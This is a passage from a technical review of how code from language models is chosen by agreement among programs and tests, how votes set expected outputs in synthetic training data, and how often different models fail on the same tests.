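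The theorem for CodeT keeps the tests fixed while the number of programs, N, grows. If a share θ′ of all programs is wrong and passes one particular set of n′ tests, this wrong set scores about θ′N × n′, while the correct set scores about θₓN × nᵧ. As N grows, the chance that CodeT ranks the wrong set above the correct one goes to zero if θₓnᵧ is larger than θ′n′, and to one if it is smaller.

In the example with 30 tests, independence makes the second case very unlikely. Wrong programs would be spread over so many combinations of passed tests that a single wrong combination could win only if fewer than about one in 9,000 programs were correct. A shared misreading removes this protection. In the earlier example, where 60% of programs and tests follow a misreading, θ′ is 0.6 and θₓ is only 0.4, so the wrong set wins.

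### Simulations and experiments

Chen, Hong and colleagues first tested B4 on simulated matrices, usually with 10 programs, 30 tests, θₓ = 0.2, θᵧ = 0.3, θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₀ = 0.1. These rates came from measurements of the model CodeGen on HumanEval. Over 20,000 repetitions for each condition, B4 beat both CodeT and counting passed tests. Its lead over CodeT was largest when there were few programs or few of them were correct. Adding programs helped CodeT and hurt counting, as the theorems predict. The simulated data followed B4's assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

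Real programs and tests don't have to follow them. The researchers used five models on HumanEval and MBPP, and Codex alone on APPS. They left out problems for which all or none of the programs were correct, since the choice makes no difference there. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the combinations, with α at 1,000 and β₀ at 100,000.

| Benchmark and model | Random program | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
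|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| MBPP, Codex | 55.1% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| APPS introductory, Codex | 36.2% | 46.4% | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

B4 with these settings beat CodeT by an average of 2.7 percentage points over all 13 combinations. The gain was largest on the APPS competition problems, where correct programs were rarest. Choosing from the largest group of matching programs, without counting tests, was right on only 3.1% of those problems, less often than choosing at random.

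The best settings varied by benchmark. A larger α helped on HumanEval and MBPP but hurt on APPS. Chen, Hong and colleagues explored the settings on the same benchmarks they used to measure success. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used B4 to reward a model during training and found that fixed settings became less accurate as the model changed.

### Calculating the probabilities exactly

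B4 takes a shortcut by assuming that a consensus set is entirely correct or entirely wrong. Under its own model, a set can also contain one correct program and a wrong one that passed the same tests by luck. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, worked out the exact probability that an individual program is correct. For a program in a set of k, it is proportional to

A = Σ C(k − 1, l − 1) × w(l), summed over l = 1, …, k

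where w(l) is the B4 score of a guess with l particular members of the set correct, and C(k − 1, l − 1) counts the ways to choose the program's l − 1 correct companions.

In the addition example, with both settings at 10, this calculation gives each adding program an 89% chance of being correct and the multiplying program an 8% chance. Adding a second multiplying program lowers the chance for each adding program to 2.5% and raises it to 95% for each multiplying program. The exact calculation leads to the same wrong choice because it still relies on the assumption that caused the error.

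Cai also derived a test of whether the exact calculation can change B4's choice. For a set of k programs, it can raise the logarithm of the score by at most

U = log[B(α + 1, N − k + 1) / B(α + k, N − k + 1)]

The choice cannot change if every rival trails by more than its own U. U is zero for a single program, so the one multiplying program in the original example could not overtake the programs that add.

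Cai compared B4 with the exact calculation on 807 passing matrices from earlier projects, using the three pairs of settings from the original experiments. Both gave the same choice in all 2,421 comparisons, and in all 4,035 comparisons on 1,345 matrices from another project. Cai then tried 80 pairs of settings on the second collection, and the choice changed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Four of these changes improved the expected success rate, five lowered it and 76 made no difference.

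Better results from B4 would therefore require different assumptions or more evidence, since the shortcut is not what limits it. Cai's data also suggest that the assumption that correct programs have identical rows often fails. In 156 of the 1,345 matrices, at least two programs passed all the available trusted tests but differed on the generated ones. Some of these programs may be wrong, however, because the project had run at most eight trusted tests per problem.

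### Giving credit for partial agreement

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* compares the strict grouping that B4 and CodeT use with a soft measure, the share of tests on which two programs agree. It proves that with m sampled test suites, the soft measure's signal-to-noise ratio (an estimate's squared mean divided by its variance) is at least m² times as high, or 100 times with ten suites. The strict measure is noisy because one disagreement changes it from 1 to 0.

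A steadier estimate isn't necessarily a better guide to correctness. A rule that gave every program the same score would have an infinite signal-to-noise ratio by this definition, but it would be useless for choosing between them. In the paper's tests with the model Qwen3-235B, strict scores followed programs' true correctness slightly more closely than soft scores did, but the soft rules generally picked a correct program more often.

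The paper also compared B4 with a soft version of counting passed tests, which scores each program by the share of tests it passes in each suite, averaged over the suites. The model wrote ten programs and ten test suites for each problem.

| Benchmark | Random program | B4 | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.4% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 18.6% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
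| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum programming) | 52.7% | 60.6% | 63.2% |

The simpler rule, counting, beat B4 on two benchmarks and tied with it on the third, although it had done much worse than B4 in the original experiments. The number of programs may explain part of the difference. The original experiments used 50 or 100 programs per problem, so many more wrong programs had a chance to pass a large number of tests.

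Counting the tests each program passes also worked better than comparing programs with each other. The two methods should work equally well on average if a model expresses its understanding of a task equally well in programs and in tests. The paper calls this property code–test calibration, and its results suggest that current models lack it.

### When the matrix cannot settle the question

Cai gives an example in which no selector that uses only the passing matrix can be reliable. Suppose there are two tests, both correct, and 96% of programs are correct. The wrong programs pass each test half the time. On average, 97% of programs then pass both tests, 1% fail both, 1% pass only the first and 1% pass only the second.

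Now suppose that both tests are wrong and only about 1% of programs are correct. The wrong programs pass each test 99% of the time, as they might if they were based on the same misreading as the tests. The expected percentages are the same as before, but the correct programs are now among those that fail both tests. A selector's success rates in the two situations cannot add up to more than 99%, so a selector that nearly always succeeds in the first situation nearly always fails in the second.

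B4's settings treat the second situation as very unlikely, so B4 chooses the majority when the number of programs is realistic. If the tests and settings stay fixed, however, enough programs will outweigh that assumption, and B4 will switch to the programs that fail both tests, even in the first situation. In a similar case where 99.9% of the programs were correct, the earliest switch Cai found was at about four billion programs. This has no practical importance, but it rules out a general guarantee that more programs make B4 more reliable.

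*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* finds a related limit when a model runs tests and revises its program over several rounds. Its bound on the total shortfall after T rounds has the form

β√(TΓ) + TΔ

where Γ measures how much the test results can still teach the model, β is a constant, and Δ is the loss caused by ambiguity in the task description. Averaged over the rounds, the first part shrinks towards zero, but Δ remains. The proof treats the model as an idealised Bayesian decision-maker, so the bound is only a rough description of a real one.

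To estimate Δ, the researchers let Qwen3-235B revise its programs for ten rounds, using either trusted tests or its own. Accuracy with trusted tests was 30.7 percentage points higher on BigCodeBench-Hard and 16.1 points higher on QiskitHumanEvalSim. The difference was close to zero on LeetCodeDataset, whose descriptions usually include worked examples. When the researchers added details of the trusted tests to the Qiskit descriptions, the model's gain from ten rounds with its own tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

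They also estimated Δ without trusted tests, from how often the model's later programs behaved differently from each other. This gave 27.1 points for BigCodeBench-Hard and 11.7 for QiskitHumanEvalSim. Both estimates were too low, as they would be if the programs shared misreadings.

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) collects new evidence instead of rescoring the matrix. It clusters the programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode does, and runs a tournament in which a language model picks which of two clusters' outputs fit the task better. The model then generates an input meant to make programs within the winning cluster produce different outputs. The method runs those programs on the input and repeats the process if their outputs differ.

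Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested their method on 25 of the released B4 programs per problem. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and benchmark, it chose correctly 13.0 percentage points more often than B4 and 16.6 points more often than CodeT. They gave B4 the best of its three settings in each combination. The comparison still gives their method an advantage, because OpenAI's o1-mini, which judged the outputs, is a much stronger model than those that wrote the programs and tests.

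## X-Coder: expected outputs set by a vote

CodeT and B4 use agreement to choose a program, so a wrong choice affects one answer. Researchers also use agreement to build training data, where a mistake can affect a model every time it trains on the same problem. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models for programming contests entirely on problems, programs and tests written by other models. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the expected output in each test is the most common output among the candidate programs.

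### The steps of dual verification

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the problems and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test inputs. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B then wrote the candidate programs. Checking 200,000 problems took 1.6 million programs and about 24 million runs, which is eight programs per problem and about 15 runs per program. Wu and colleagues call the checking procedure dual verification. For each problem, it works as follows:

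1. Run every program on every input. On each input, the most common output becomes the expected output.
2. Give each test a weight from 1 to 4 according to the size of its input file, on the assumption that larger inputs are harder.
3. Divide the tests at random into two halves.
4. On the first half, add up the weights of the tests that each program passes. The program with the highest total is the provisional reference solution.
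5. On the second half, the validation part, count the tests that each program passes, ignoring the weights. If the same program comes first again, keep the problem. Otherwise, discard it.

The paper's main text describes a looser fifth step that requires only a "competitively high" score on the second half. The chosen program becomes an example for the model to imitate, and the tests in the first half provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

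The first step sets no minimum share of votes. If two of eight programs agree and the other six each give a different output, the output of those two becomes the expected output.

The validation half protects against choosing a program that came first by luck on a few inputs. It cannot detect a shared mistake, because the same vote set the expected outputs in both halves. Suppose five of the eight programs are based on the same misreading of the problem, which changes the output on 30% of inputs, and the other three are correct. The vote is wrong on about 30% of the inputs in each half. A program with the misreading passes every test, while a correct one passes about 70%, so the procedure keeps the problem with a wrong reference solution and wrong tests.

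Selecting programs this way still helped. A small model trained on selected programs for 64,000 problems scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% for one trained on unselected programs.

### How often the vote was wrong

To measure the errors, Wu and colleagues took 500 problems with known outputs from TACO-verified, a collection of real contest problems. Each problem had 20 tests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the candidate programs, and the researchers compared the majority output on each input with the known one. The table shows how often they matched.

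| Source of the problems | 4 programs | 8 programs | 16 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 problems | 94.39% | 94.73% | 95.13% |
| AtCoder | 94.75% | 95.00% | 96.61% |
| CodeChef | 92.80% | 92.80% | 92.80% |
| Codeforces | 94.44% | 94.81% | 95.06% |

The paper describes the result for eight programs as a 5.27% false-positive rate. This is the share of test inputs on which the majority output differed from the true one (100% minus 94.73%). With 10,000 inputs, that is 527 wrong expected outputs. "False-positive rate" usually means the share of wrong answers that a check accepts, which this experiment did not measure. The 5.27% is also not the share of problems with a wrong test, or the share of correct programs that the tests reject.

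Using four times as many programs removed only about an eighth of the errors, and none for CodeChef. Most of the remaining errors are therefore probably wrong answers that several programs share.

Adding a second model helped more. In another comparison on 500 TACO-verified problems, a vote among four DeepSeek-R1 programs gave the right output on 89.91% of inputs. This rose to 92.55% with two programs each from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and to 92.94% with four from each. The second model may have made different mistakes, or it may just have been more accurate. Four DeepSeek-R1 programs had reached 94.39% in the first experiment, and the paper does not explain the gap. The true error rate could therefore be well above 5.27%.

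Both experiments used existing test inputs, but for an invented problem a model has to write the inputs too. Wu and colleagues tried this on problems from CodeContests. Known correct solutions passed 77.4% of the tests when the model wrote the inputs directly, and 87.9% when it used a software library for generating contest data. The candidate programs agreed more on the directly written inputs (82.0%, compared with 78.8%), even though those tests were less accurate.

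### From wrong tests to faulty suites

If each expected output has a 5.27% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 tests for a problem are right is 0.9473^20, or about 34%. About two thirds of the suites would then contain at least one wrong test, although the average is only about one per suite.

If the errors cluster, they affect far fewer problems. The table spreads the same 527 errors over 500 suites in three ways.

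| Distribution of the errors | Suites with at least one wrong test |
|---|---|
| Independent | 331 (66%) |
| Ten or eleven in each affected suite | about 50 (10%) |
| All 20 tests wrong in each affected suite | about 26 (5%) |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth. With eight candidates per problem, the chosen reference solutions passed 92.15% of the true tests, and 85.0% of the solutions passed all 20. If the failures had been independent, only about 19% would have done so. All the failures came from 75 programs, averaging ten or eleven each. These are failures of the chosen programs rather than wrong expected outputs, but a mistake shared by the candidates would cause both.

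Wu and colleagues also had people check 150 of the invented problems. The expected outputs were wrong for 12.7% of them, and the reference solutions were wrong equally often. This rate is a share of problems, so it is comparable to the 10% in the table, not to the 5.27%.

One fault caused 94% of the wrong labels. Some problems asked for a function without specifying how to read the input or print the result, and their tests expected an empty output. Programs that only define a function print nothing, so they all agreed on that output. The researchers added a rule to remove such tests. Few errors remained, but the human checkers may have missed some, since a classifier rated 90% of a sample of the invented problems as suited to very strong contestants.

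### Voting on whole sets of outputs, or on tests

*rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research, uses a stricter vote called mutual verification. GPT-4o generated about 1.57 million problems from 37,754 human-written ones. For each generated problem, the model QwQ-32B wrote 16 programs, which the researchers ran on at least 50 inputs. They kept the problem only if at least 60% of the programs gave identical outputs on every input. X-Coder votes on each input separately, so the expected outputs for a problem may come from different groups of programs, and there may be no single program that produces all of them.

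X-Coder checked the voting on 64 human-written problems with 3,150 inputs in total. The expected outputs were right for 96.8% of the inputs, compared with 12.7% when GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly. This check took a separate vote on each input, so it did not test the requirement to agree on all of them. The sample is also small if errors cluster, because with about 49 inputs per problem, two or three badly mislabelled problems could account for all the errors.

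ConVerTest, the method in *Consistency Meets Verification*, votes on the tests themselves. The model writes a test that calls the function but has no expected result, then completes it several times. ConVerTest keeps the most common completion, ignoring differences in formatting and variable names. It then uses CodeT's consensus sets to select a candidate program and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

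The researchers judged the tests' validity using the reference implementations of two benchmarks, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP (161 hand-written Python problems). Across three models, 51–77% of tests were valid after the vote and 84–91% after the check with programs. The program check also discarded 4–11% of the valid tests.

| | X-Coder | rStar-Coder | ConVerTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vote compares | Outputs on one input | Outputs on all inputs together | Completions of one test |
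| Minimum agreement | None | 60%, or 40% for some harder problems | None |
| What the method discards | Problems | Problems | Tests |
| Correct in the check against true answers | 94.7% | 96.8% | 84–91% |

The percentages in the last row come from different problems and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, many of ConVerTest's problems require real software libraries, and a test can be invalid because it calls a library function incorrectly.

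### Why a wrong expected output does lasting harm

An expected output set by a vote is a pseudo-label. X-Coder keeps this label fixed, while some other methods vote again during training. If the label is wrong, the test rejects correct programs every time the model trains on that problem.

X-Coder's reward for a working program is five times the share of tests it passes. Wu and colleagues argue that a faulty test therefore shifts the reward only slightly, and that these shifts partly cancel out because training compares eight programs on the same tests. The shifts cancel out if all eight programs fail the faulty test. But a vote tends to go wrong when many programs share a mistake, and programs with that mistake pass the resulting faulty tests. If six of 20 expected outputs are wrong in this way, a program with the mistake gets the full reward of 5 and a correct program gets 3.5. Training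 then makes the mistake more common. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover such errors.

Invalid inputs can also penalise correct programs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a validator that accepted an input violating one of the problem's conditions. The resulting test rejected correct answers from the model Qwen3-32B.

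Wrong tests look fairly harmless in experiments where the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) gave each test a 10% chance of having its result reversed for every program in a group. Qwen3 8B's final score on MBPP was 0.881, compared with 0.884 without errors. However, the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a test that rejected correct programs once would usually accept them the next time.

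Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors that stay fixed in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using a model's own wrong answers to maths problems as labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The effect may be weaker for code, because a maths problem has only one label, while a suite of 20 tests with one wrong still has 19 good ones.

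The kind of error also matters. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and the errors only delayed its progress. When the checker accepted wrong answers that the model could easily learn to produce, performance levelled off early or collapsed. A wrong expected output can cause a checker both to reject correct programs and to accept wrong ones, and changing a correct program's format does not help it pass. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency.

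### Which problems survive the vote

Some training pipelines still discard problems without enough agreement. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one that drops a problem if fewer than half of the sampled solutions give the most common answer. This removes ambiguous and unsolvable problems, but also valid ones that are hard for the model.

*rStar-Coder* kept only 24% of its invented problems. It kept 33% of those based on the contest site AtCoder and 7% of those based on the International Olympiad in Informatics. Difficulty cannot fully explain this gap, because it kept 34% of the problems based on another olympiad, the USA Computing Olympiad. To keep more hard problems, *rStar-Coder* lowered the threshold from 60% to 40% for those based on Codeforces problems rated above 1600.

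Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong programs all behave differently. The chance that at least 10 of 16 programs agree, as the 60% threshold requires, is 6%. At the 40% threshold, which requires seven, it is 47%. If the wrong programs instead all share one mistake, the 60% threshold still has a 6% chance of keeping the problem with the right outputs, but a 53% chance of keeping it with the wrong ones. Among problems this hard, the filter mostly keeps those on which the programs make the same mistake.

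Wu and colleagues also discard a problem if GPT-5 passes none of its tests. This filter removed about 37% of the problems. They argue that such problems are probably ambiguous or incomplete, but some may just be too hard for GPT-5.

Nobody knows how many of the discarded invented problems were valid. *FLAMES* (2025) measured how often a different filter, in which a model judges whether a maths problem is solvable, discards valid problems. On 500 real problems, the filter rejected 14% of the easiest and 49% of the hardest.

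Requiring agreement also favours easy tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) points out that challenging test cases often fail rStar-Coder's mutual verification. Suppose eight of 16 programs are correct and the other eight each mishandle repeated numbers in a different way. If no input contains a repeated number, all 16 programs agree and the problem is kept. If even one input contains a repeated number, only the eight correct programs agree, so the problem falls below the 60% threshold and is removed.

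## Twelve models on 224 problems: how often they fail together

X-Coder chose each expected output by vote, so the output was wrong whenever enough programs made the same mistake. Adding a second model seemed to help. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often model-written programs fail on the same tests, and whether changing the model, the programming language or the prompt helps.

### The programs and the tests

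The 224 problems come from PROBE, a collection of 1,651 programming-contest problems. Each comes with human-written solutions and 150 programs that six language models had already written. The study dropped 824 problems as too hard because fewer than half of these programs passed at least a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy because more than half passed at least 95%. It also dropped 255 problems whose human-written solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines, and six that allowed several valid outputs.

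Nogueira and colleagues then built new tests for these problems. GPT-5-mini, which wrote none of the programs in the study, produced scripts that generate inputs, and it checked that the inputs obeyed each problem's rules. The human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs, which gave the study trusted answers for counting failures. Each problem has ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, which use boundary values such as the largest permitted input. The tests caught 86.1% of the small faults that a tool inserted into the human-written solutions.

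Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, along with several much smaller ones. Each model received three prompts: the task alone, the task with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the task with a request for an unconventional solution. Five samples for each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total.

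Three basic tests served as a screen, much like the 200 tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Of the programs, 40.8% failed the screen, 40.2% passed every test, and 19.0% passed the screen but failed a later test. The results on overlapping failures come only from this last group, because programs that passed every test had no failures to compare. Nogueira and colleagues tried several stricter and looser screens, and their main conclusions did not change.

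### Measuring the overlap between two programs

Suppose that program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ. If the failures of each program fall on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is

E = FᵢFⱼ / T

The overlap score compares this with the observed number, O:

z = (O − E) / √V, where V = FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))

For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share an average of 6 × 6/30 = 1.2 failures by chance. The standard deviation, √V, is about 0.89. If the programs share three failures, the score is (3 − 1.2)/0.89, or about 2.0. If they share all six, it is 5.4. A score of zero means that the programs share as many failures as expected by chance, and a negative score means that they tend to fail on different tests.

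This z describes a single pair of programs, whereas Knight and Leveson's described all their programs at once. It also takes the number of failures as given, so two bad programs don't get a high score just because both fail often.

With T tests, the highest possible score is √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20.6. Dividing a score by this maximum gives the ordinary correlation between the two programs' failures.

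### How often the programs failed together

On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs had failures that overlapped significantly more than chance predicts, and the mean score was 2.04. On edge cases, the share was 71.8% and the mean score was 3.39. The score rose partly because there were more edge-case tests. The two means convert to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, assuming the three screening tests were in addition to the ten ordinary ones.

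With so few tests, the share of significant pairs also depends on how significance is calculated. If two programs each fail only one test out of ten, and it is the same test, they get the maximum score of 3, but this would happen by chance one time in ten. The usual z-score cut-off would count such a pair as significant, but an exact calculation would not. Nogueira and colleagues don't say which they used.

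The choice of model mattered most. Two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than two from different models on ordinary inputs, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. For prompts, the difference on ordinary inputs was only 0.03. Language had a moderate effect. Pairs of Python programs averaged 2.34, while a Python program and a Java program averaged 1.88. C and C++ programs had more in common, averaging 2.09.

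Some combinations of models were much better than others. The pair of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.80, compared with 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models.

The programs' text shows a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines wording, syntax and data flow, two C++ programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for two from different models. Using the same prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the similarity.

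### How much voting gained

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated votes among three or five programs. A group passes a test if most of its members do, and counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. They compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

Suppose two programs each fail 2 of 20 tests and a third passes them all. Only one of the three is fully correct, so their average reliability is 0.33. If failures were independent, both faulty programs would fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The vote would then pass all 20 tests with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, a gain of 0.49. In practice, the vote passes all 20 tests only if the two faulty programs never fail the same one. Redundancy effectiveness is the total actual gain over many such groups, divided by the total expected gain.

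| Programs in the group | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to roughly 0.95. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the totals from the screen, where only 68% of the surviving programs (40.2 out of 59.2) were fully correct. Averaging by problem or leaving out the edge cases might explain part of the gap, but the paper doesn't discuss the gap.

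Groups of five programs from a single model were more reliable than mixed groups, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is because more of the strong models' programs passed the screen, so strong models supplied more of the single-model groups. Effectiveness is the fairer comparison, and for all twelve models it was higher with other models' programs than with more of their own.

Even so, no combination beat the best model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Someone who needs one answer would do better with GPT-OSS, but a tester looking for disagreements could still benefit from GPT-4.1-mini's program, since it may be right where GPT-OSS's is wrong.

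The simulation is also stricter than a vote on outputs. If two of five programs are right and the other three each give a different wrong output, the right output is the most common one, but the simulation counts a failure.

Mixing models also helps because one model may solve problems that another cannot. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled programs from ten fairly small models. A perfect selector could have solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. But choosing the programs whose text most resembled the others tended to select mistakes that many programs shared.

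### The faults behind the failures

To find out why programs failed together, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. They chose the problems mainly for their very high or very low overlap scores, so the results don't show how common each kind of fault is.

Where overlap was high, the cause was usually obvious. In one problem, many programs repeated a step K times instead of using a short formula, so they ran out of time on the large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. In another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory.

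Programs whose failures overlapped little often failed for the same reason. In one problem, a program must decide whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on where they lie. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake, relying on totals such as the size of the grid. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. The shared mistake matters less to a tester who compares outputs, because the outputs still differ when programs fail on different inputs.

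The timeouts and crashes are also less dangerous than the overlap scores suggest, because they count as coincident failures but can't be mistaken for correct output. The study recorded only whether each program passed or failed, so it doesn't show how often two programs gave the same wrong output.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) did compare the programs' outputs in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, using two small models on easy LiveCodeBench problems. They sampled six programs per problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. When all six programs came from one model, at least five had exactly the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%, a much larger drop than the overlap scores would suggest.

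### What difficulty and selection do to the results

As Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, two programs can have a high overlap score without making the same mistake if some tests are harder than others. Suppose only 12 of 30 tests are hard, and each program fails a random 6 of those 12. They share three failures on average, which gives a score of about 2.0. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but difficulty still varies within each group.

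The scores therefore show that the programs fail together, but not that they reason alike. That difference does not matter for voting, since the majority fails either way. The comparison between same-model and different-model pairs is also fairly reliable. Both kinds of pair faced the same tests, so difficulty alone would not explain why failures overlap more in same-model pairs.

The study also kept only 14% of PROBE's problems, those of middling difficulty, so the 0.44 is not an average for programming in general. It removed easy problems, where most programs are right and voting has little to add, and hard ones, which made up half the collection. Most programs are wrong on the hard problems, so a vote could do much worse on them than it did here.

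The twelve models also do not include the largest ones, and several are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which used a single task, also found more coincident failures than independence predicts. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems may even favour independent failures, because their descriptions are clearer than most real specifications.

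### Errors that language models share in general

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to see whether two models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers from two leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues calculated how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

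On Helm, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among each question's three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

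These chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If most people who misunderstand a question choose B, two models can both choose B just because they share that common misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Errors in the official answers would have a similar effect, since two accurate models would agree on the right answer and the measure would count their agreement as a shared mistake.

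In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. To correct for tempting options, they estimated how often each pair of models would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on the wrong answers of the other 36. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than that, so tempting options don't explain all of the agreement.

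Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others, as a tester does with a pseudo-oracle. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched the grader's, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it counted their correct answers as wrong when the grader's were wrong.

A larger panel doesn't remove all such errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 hard science questions, but on none of 530 maths problems. Four of the six cases were genuine shared errors, each due to a common convention or rule of thumb. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

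### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which also takes account of how confident each model is. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The agreement expected from two independent models is

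c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. CAPA is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions. Their expected agreement if they were independent is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.80, κ is 0.42. A κ of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

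Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its own band from other developers. On both benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy. They checked whether hard questions caused the trend, but κ was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions. Training models to follow instructions may contribute to the trend. Without that training, a Falcon3 model had a κ of 0.04 with a Llama model and 0.02 with a Mistral model of similar accuracy. For the instruction-trained versions, the values were 0.17 and 0.16.

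Nogueira and colleagues' stronger models failed less like the others, which seems to be the opposite result. But the others were mostly weaker models, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar strength. Both results can hold, because a strong model can fail differently from weak ones and still fail much like another strong one.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table shows their published regression's predictions of how often two models from different companies give the same answer when both are wrong. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy.

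| Pair of models | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 45% | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 37% | 58% |
| Both weak | 39% | 52% |

On both leaderboards, pairs of strong models agree most. Pairs of one strong and one weak model agree much less, and on HuggingFace they agree slightly less than pairs of weak models.

The kind of task probably matters too. A weak model that guesses on a multiple-choice question spreads its wrong answers over the options, so two weak models often give different wrong answers. In programming, weak models made the same simple mistakes, such as the slow loop, and failed on the same tests. The strongest models avoided that mistake, so their remaining failures looked more distinctive.

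Some comparisons make strong models look more different from other models than they are. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, measured the similarity of two models by the share of questions both got wrong. Weaker open-weight models failed together most often, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. But an accurate model scores lower on this measure simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

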